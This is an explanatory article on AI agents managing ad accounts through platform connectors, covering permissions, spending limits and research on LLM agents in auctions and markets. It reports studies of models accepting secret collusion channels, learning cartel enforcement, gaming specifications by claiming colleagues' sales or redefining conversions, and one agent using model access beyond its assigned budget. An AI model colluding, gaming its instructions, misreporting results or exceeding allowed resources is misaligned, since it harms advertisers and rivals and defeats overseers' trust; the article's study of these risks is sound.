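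| Amazon | Campaigns and account settings | View-only access to campaigns | The advertiser reviews and approves the campaign |
| Google | Nothing through the official connector | The connector is already read-only | None needed |

Google's restriction is less strict than it seems because the company also offers a companion tool that helps an AI assistant write scripts for changing an account. Someone would still have to run the script with the right credentials, but a coding agent might be able to do that too.

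Creating campaigns in a paused state protects an advertiser only if a person decides when to activate them. On X, the agent has a tool for activating campaigns itself. On Meta, the request for confirmation comes from the AI client, which another company may have built. The pause also covers only new campaigns, so an agent with full editing rights could raise the budget of a running one unless the advertiser had set a rule against it. Levitan and Patel suggest giving agents read-only access or requiring approval at first, then granting more freedom as trust develops.

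Neither Meta's announcement nor X's guide sets a separate limit on how much an agent can spend, but an account's ordinary limits still help. LeadEnforce's *Meta Ad Account Spending Limits Explained*, a marketing vendor's guide, says that Meta stops every campaign in an account once total spending reaches the account's limit. Another vendor's guide, Porter Metrics' *Meta Ads MCP ban*, reports that Meta allows four budget changes an hour for a group of ads and ten changes a day to a spending limit. Neither rule restricts the size of a change, so an agent could raise a $100 budget to $1,600 within an hour by doubling it four times.

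### Has an agent misused an ad budget?

The platforms' documents and the trade coverage of these launches contain no confirmed case of an AI agent misusing an advertiser's budget. This is weak evidence of safety, because the connectors are only months old and an advertiser that lost money might not disclose the loss.

Most of the reported problems concern access to accounts. Jon Loomer's *AI-Related Ad Account Shutdowns, Meta AI Chat, and More* discusses advertisers who lost their accounts in connection with AI tools. Porter Metrics says Meta flags changes made faster than a person could make them, such as a hundred new campaigns in two minutes. An agent could be flagged for this while doing exactly what its user wanted.

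*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a research run in which an agent used model access outside its assigned budget, but the agent was not an advertising system.

### Agents told to cooperate

There are no field cases, so the best evidence comes from experiments, whose results depend heavily on the prompt. Unlike simpler bidding software, a language model may lower its bids just because someone asked it to, so the results should be interpreted alongside the exact wording of the prompt.

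Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran an experiment that resembles two advertisers sharing one type of impression in proportion to their budgets. Google's Gemini Pro played each bidder in a separate session. Each bidder paid its bid and received a share of a resource:

profit = 2 × own bid / total bids − own bid

The table shows profits for several pairs of bids, if both bidders value the whole resource at 2.

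| First agent's bid | Second agent's bid | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.34 |

When both bidders bid 0.50, neither can gain by changing its own bid. Both would do better at 0.10, because they would still split the resource equally and pay less. But either could then gain by raising its bid to about 0.35, so low bids are hard to sustain without some form of cooperation.

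When prompted to maximise their profit in the current round and ignore later ones, agents moved to the competitive bids. A different prompt specified ten rounds and included an explanation that everyone would profit if all bids fell by the same factor. It also included instructions to establish low bids, signal cooperation by bidding well below the competitive level, and punish a rival that exploited them. The agents cut their bids from 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2 within two rounds. In the third round, the first agent kept its bid at 0.1, writing in its reasoning that its profit had already risen and that the rival might soon match its bid. Over three successive runs of ten rounds, the pair's total profit approached the maximum possible.

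Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate when they play several rounds of a game in which both sides can gain. However, bids fell most clearly when the prompt supplied the whole strategy. When agents were asked to maximize total profit over several rounds but weren't told how, they changed their actions slowly, and the results depended on their random opening moves.

Larger groups of agents also cooperated when they could see every bid, but not when they saw only the total. This is somewhat reassuring for ad auctions, where advertisers rarely see each rival's bids.

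### Agents told how to reason

A prompt can also change how rivals' bids relate to each other, even if it doesn't mention rivals. In *Beyond Independent Values*, Sheng and Guo (2026) had language models act as advertisers competing to appear in a chatbot's answer. Each agent, usually OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, received a brand profile, the user's conversation with the chatbot and a signal of current demand that all the brands shared. It then returned a bid.

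Sheng and Guo tried seven kinds of prompt on two models. When they prompted agents to judge the conversation, the correlation between rivals' bids was 0.78, where 1 would mean the bids rose and fell exactly together. When they prompted agents to calculate, the correlation was 0.06, and most of the bids were close to zero.

Each auction stood alone, so the agents had no chance to develop cooperation, even though their near-zero bids might look like bid suppression. The high correlation also has an innocent explanation. If a user asks for hiking boots for a trip next month, every boot brand has a reason to bid more. An investigator who treated similar bids as evidence of a cartel would wrongly suspect the agents that judged the conversation, when they were only responding to the same customer.

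The platform can also earn more by using the correlation, because a high bid from one brand suggests that the conversation is valuable to the others. An auction that used this information to set prices earned 37.84 cents on average, compared with 34.66 cents for a version that treated the brands' values as independent. When the agents were told to calculate, the gain fell from 9.2% to 2.5%. An advertiser's choice of prompt could therefore affect what its rivals pay, even if nobody intended it to.

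### Do agents form cartels without being asked?

Most research on cartels among language models concerns sellers, who gain from high prices just as ad buyers gain from low ones. Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that high prices alone don't prove collusion. A cartel also needs enforcement, meaning that a member who cheats must expect a response from the others that makes cheating unprofitable.

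They tested for this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to change its price for a single period, and comparing its rival's response with what happened in the original. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81 and one cuts its price to 1.63. If the rival also moves to 1.63, it has matched the whole cut. A seller maximizing only its immediate profit would match between 29% and 44% of the cut, so they looked for a stronger reaction.

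The agents' main prompt set the goal of earning the highest total profit and never mentioned competition, collusion or punishment. Of nine language models that set prices from prompts, without further training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished cheating. It did so with a prompt from earlier research, matching price cuts in full, and only two of its eight sessions produced cartel-like outcomes. Many of the other agents wrote about price wars but never started one, so an agent's stated plans are poor evidence of what it will do.

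Some high prices came from a crude rule. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in the market by ten, which shouldn't affect a real strategy. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the price set by one small model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 1.86 to 0.98 because the model had been anchoring on the size of the numbers. A competition authority that saw only the second result might have mistaken it for evidence of a near-perfect cartel.

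Tran and Yu then trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning, and the result depended on its training partner:

- Against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup and ignored its rival's price cuts.
- Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish a cut.
- Against a rival that repeatedly undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, this was enough to enforce high prices, though only against large cuts.

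The agents trained against the second and third kinds of rival later played against copies of themselves. Both types could earn about 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel, but only those trained against the cheater could enforce that outcome. No prompt requested this strategic behaviour. The agents learned it through specialised training in a simple game, and connecting an off-the-shelf model to an ad account involves no such training.

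The information an agent receives can matter as much as its prompt. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, much as the highest bidder wins the impression in a first-price auction. Agents that set a price every period and saw their rivals' past prices could keep prices high together. Other agents, whose prompt did not ask them to coordinate, saw only a summary of their own results and updated a range of prices every 25 periods. Their prices moved towards the competitive level.

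When the two kinds of agent met in a related test, one sometimes set a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it, but both prices stayed above cost. An advertiser's agent that receives periodic campaign reports is closer to the second kind, so there is some reason to expect competition. But a platform or agency that gave its agents a full history of rivals' bids would create conditions more like those of the first kind.

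Language models may also accept a way to collude when offered one. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a secret channel for talking to one other player, or secret hints to share with that player. The offer described both tools as unfair to everyone else, and the models were free to refuse. Ten of the twelve accepted each tool at least 98% of the time.

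Asking the models to win explains only part of this behaviour. After Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but it still accepted the secret channel every time. The eight models with publicly available weights didn't change their answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, the two models that had refused, often accepted when the offer no longer mentioned unfairness. Claude then took the secret channel every time and the hints about half the time. The tests used a bluffing card game and a game about gathering apples, so the rates don't carry over to advertising. The models also didn't invent the secret channel. But if a software vendor offered Ann's and Ben's agents a private way to "share market insights", neutral wording might be enough to get them to use it.

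### How often do language models game their instructions?

An ad-buying agent could also exploit its instructions without cooperating with anyone. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured this kind of specification gaming in eight settings, from programming to customer service.

Their sales setting most resembles managing an ad account. On the last day of the quarter, a model has to record confirmed sales from its emails, but there aren't enough valid ones to reach its quota. It can make up the difference by claiming a colleague's sale or recording one with too large a discount. An advertising agent with a strict cost target and permission to redefine conversions would have a similar incentive to cheat.

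All the leading models in the study gamed their specifications at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. The sales setting had one of the three highest average rates of gaming. These models are all at least a generation old, so current models may have different rates.

Training seems to contribute to gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its original rate. The average rise was 301% in programming settings, which resemble much of the training, and 43% in the others. Letting a model reason for longer also tended to increase gaming, but the effect was weak and varied between settings.

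An ordinary autobidder's gaming comes from its own reward or formula, but a language model can game the measures in an ad account it has never seen because of a general tendency it learned in earlier training.

When the prompt named the exploit and told the model not to use it, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. Gaming dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but by much less in programming. Letting models skip an impossible task also worked well in one setting, where the prompt asked them to summarise a missing article. With that option, Grok 4 invented a summary 7% of the time, and every other model did so less than 3% of the time.

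These instructions probably worked better than an advertiser's would, because the researchers knew in advance which exploit to forbid. A shop might tell its agent not to change the conversion tag but forget to forbid it from shifting spending to customers who were about to buy anyway. Where a platform allows it, removing the agent's permission to change budgets or conversion settings is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to change them.
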